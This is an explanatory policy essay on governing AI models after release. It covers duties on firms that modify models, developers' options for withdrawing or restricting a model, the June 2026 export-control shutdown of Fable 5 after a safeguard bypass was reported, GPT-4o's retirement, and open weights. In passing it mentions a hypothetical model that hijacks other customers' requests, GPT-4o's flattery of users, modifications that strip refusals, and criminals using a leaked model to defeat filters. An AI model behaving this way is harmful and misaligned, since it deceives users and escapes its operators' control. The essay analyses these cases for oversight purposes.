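Direct duties on firms that modify models would let a regulator act against the firm that caused the problem, but the regulator would have a very large number of firms and models to oversee. Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 in 2023. Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms, which may leave the market or disregard the law. Many small firms also lack the information to judge their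 own changes.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and placing duties on the original developer as part of any regulation of powerful models. They would place duties directly on those who modify models only if enough harm occurs despite these measures. They found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, though this may be partly because people rarely check whether the model had been modified.

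If direct duties become necessary, they suggest applying them only to people who modify an already regulated model. The modifier must also have knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards, or have other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Anyone covered would register with the authorities and show that the risk had not increased too far, or that new protections had reduced it.

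This would spare most harmless firms, but it depends heavily on what the modifier knows. The hospital's software firm could accidentally destroy a model's refusals and have no reason to suspect it because it never ran a test. A firm that tested and found the damage would come under the law, so the rule would give firms a reason not to test.

Requiring every business that supplies a modified model to test it and keep records could prevent this. The business would put the same few hundred harmful and harmless requests to the model before and after the change, and keep the results. It would also record where it got the model and which businesses it supplied, as EU law already requires of food companies. These records would let a regulator trace a faulty model without having to approve every version in advance. A small firm could afford this, though people who remove safeguards on purpose would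 presumably not keep such records.

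## Can a released model be withdrawn?

When harm is traced to a model that runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw or restrict the model within hours. Once the developer has published the weights, it can no longer do either, although other companies can make the model harder to find and to run on a large scale.

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams adapted companies' methods of responding to cyberattacks for use with models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They describe five kinds of response, which all take preparation and which a developer can combine.

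| Response | Examples | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an abuser, or cut off everyone except an approved list | Checks on who customers are, and a list of those who can't safely lose access |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Limits that the developer can set separately for each customer |
| Limit capabilities | Filter answers, withdraw fine-tuning, shorten the text the model can take in | Tested filters, and a warning to customers whose long prompts would stop working |
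| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | Contract terms that allow it, and knowledge of what customers do |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, and perhaps earlier versions too | Someone with authority to decide, fallbacks for customers, and a test for bringing the model back |

In one hypothetical case, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts. Users discover that the model can now work for long stretches as an agent, and some use it to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a list it had made beforehand, such as emergency services.

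Shutdown harms customers most, and in some industries people could die. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to require a fallback for safety-critical uses, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The leaflets and telephone number in the hospital's contract are one example. An older model is the most convenient choice, but it may have the same fault as the new one, and the developer may need weeks to find out whether it does.

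The plan also has to specify who may act. In another invented case, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests overnight. By 5 am the security team has concluded that there was a hack but doesn't know the cause. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down, as the plan allows. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself was responsible. Companies that rent out the developer's model or hold a copy of its weights have to agree in advance to follow such decisions.

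A developer that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could insure one another against part of the loss, as shipowners do. They also point out that early withdrawals were easy. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either.

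### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received an order from the US government at 5.21 pm Eastern Time that Friday. The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

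The government ordered a restriction on users, but Anthropic could not apply it, so the restriction became a full shutdown. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, collected both sides' accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, according to IAPP's *The global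 implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a threat to national security.

The claim that there was no earlier word is hard to accept as stated. Politico reported several calls between Amodei and senior officials before the order, and Anthropic itself said that the government had described the bypass to it verbally. But engineers can't check a verbal description the way they can check written evidence, and Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern.

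Anthropic has the better evidence on the severity of the problem. It tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and reported that they could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did, so the product customers got back was slightly different.

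Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it on those platforms.

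In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick's letter says the Department may bring back the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the government, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. Four members of Congress had asked for such criteria in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and had also asked who in the administration decides when the public regains access to a model.

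### Was it an export?

Lutnick's Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The Department can send one without first consulting the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. One is a statute on interim controls for emerging technology, and the other is a regulation about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China. The regulation is an odd basis for an order that covers foreigners from every country.

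The main legal doubt is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt. Under American rules, someone who releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can extract part of the technology by training its own model on enough answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the same rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control even though people can reverse engineer it too.

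Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the government's case more seriously. An answer that would help somebody build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters don't work. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted the existing law covered it.

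No court ruled on whether the letter was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future administration could therefore use the same kind of letter again, and its legality would still be in doubt.

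### What the shutdown meant for customers

British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. If a hospital's assistant had depended on the model and handled 200,000 conversations a year, about 9,900 of them would have fallen in the 18 days before the controls ended.

The software firm could have switched the assistant to Claude Opus 4.8 that evening, but patients would then have been using an untested configuration. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check their validation procedures and promises to customers before they reroute requests. It also tells them to look for forgotten connections, such as a test system or an automatic setting that always calls the newest model. A firm that had already tested a second model and kept the results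 up to date could have switched safely within the hour.

Contracts also fit the situation poorly. Spencer Fane observes that an 18-day suspension is too long for the small credits that suppliers give for outages, and may be too short to let a customer end the contract. The exit clause suggested earlier for the hospital would not cover it, since that clause applies only after 30 days. Spencer Fane recommends remedies that increase with the length of the suspension, starting with notice and lower fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract.

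### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model can cause problems even when the developer chooses the date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. On 29 January 2026, the company announced a second removal for 13 February, giving ordinary users 15 days' notice.

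OpenAI's reason for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. The figure probably understates how many people wanted to use the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts by protesters and found signs of personal attachment to the model in 402 (27%). Other protesters complained about work, including one who called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Some paying customers objected to losing the right to choose their tools. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) gathered comments expressing similar attachment in Japanese and English. A Japanese user described crying all morning, and an English-speaking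 user compared the change to losing a companion.

Users kept protesting after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts from the "Keep4o" movement by theme. About 30% dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and almost 10% with users' rights and the limits of a provider's power to change its models. The posts come only from people who cared enough to write, so they are a poor guide to how the average user felt, but they are better evidence of the kinds of loss a withdrawal can cause.

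Longer notice would have helped the people whose work depended on GPT-4o, but probably not those who were attached to it. Such attachment could also make it harder to withdraw a model for safety reasons. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, and its April 2025 update was criticized for flattery. If a developer withdrew a model because it manipulated its users, some of those users could be the ones who fought hardest to keep it. OpenAI gave way to users in August 2025, when it had no safety reason to refuse, and a company that had such a reason might give way too.

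### Copies of open weights

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o and later restore it because it had kept the weights and almost nobody else had them. A developer cannot withdraw a model this way once it has published the weights. Each copy is an ordinary file that people can run without contacting the developer, so a recall would require every holder to delete their copy, including holders nobody can identify. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because most of its restrictions could not be enforced on them. The same problem arises if someone steals a closed model's weights.

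R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to export controls on software because such controls depend on physical chokepoints, where inspectors can count goods and track them by serial number. This objection is very strong for open weights but weak for Fable 5, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the model went offline within hours.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can still take down a model's page. That would break programs that fetch the weights from the site when they run, unless they had already saved a copy. It would also stop casual users from finding the model. But determined users could get it from another site, or find a copy uploaded under a different name.

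Cloud companies have more power, because most large-scale use of AI runs on their machines. In an appendix based largely on unpublished work by Lennart Heim, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, such as more than 1,000 chips for three months. If police reported a harmful service, the cloud company could find out who runs it and shut it down. But tracing the service to one customer may require intrusive monitoring, and the method misses small users. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per weight, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

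The developer can also publish a corrected version. Careful companies will probably switch, particularly if the new version is better at their work, and the software firm behind the hospital's assistant would have good reason to. A corrected version deals with accidental faults fairly well, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the old model because of its fault. The remaining defences against that person are outside the model. In one of the invented cases in *Deployment Corrections*, criminals use a leaked model to break through another company's filters, and the targeted company gets a copy of the model and uses it to train better filters.

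### Powers to block a model

Most people on both sides of the June dispute accepted that a government may sometimes need to stop a model, but they disagreed about how. Days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated in its statement on the order that it supported such a power if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

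The administration's position has been less consistent. Its executive order of 2 June 2026, as quoted by Spencer Fane, disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the administration took a model off the market by letter. According to Nolan, an official then told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. In practice this is a licensing requirement, but there are no published rules for getting a licence.

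In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

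A court hearing would have helped in June, since a judge could have asked to see the evidence before hundreds of millions of people lost a product. Based on what is publicly known, the government would probably have failed to show an imminent catastrophe. But the advocates are right that the test is demanding. A danger that builds up slowly might never count as imminent, and testers often can't say when somebody will misuse an ability they have found.

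In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes letting the government block risky training, so that it could act before a model is finished. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was shaping rules to suit itself.

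That suspicion is reasonable when a company drafts its own regulation, and large developers can afford assessments that small ones would struggle to pay for. But it is a better reason to have others write the rules than to have no rules. Sacks had also defended the June order, which gave officials more freedom to act against a single company than a statute providing for a court hearing would.

The timing of a block matters most for open weights. A court order to switch off Anthropic's Fable 5 would still work a month after launch, but it would come far too late if the developer had published the weights. A government that has to wait until the risk is imminent could therefore win its case after the model can no longer be blocked.
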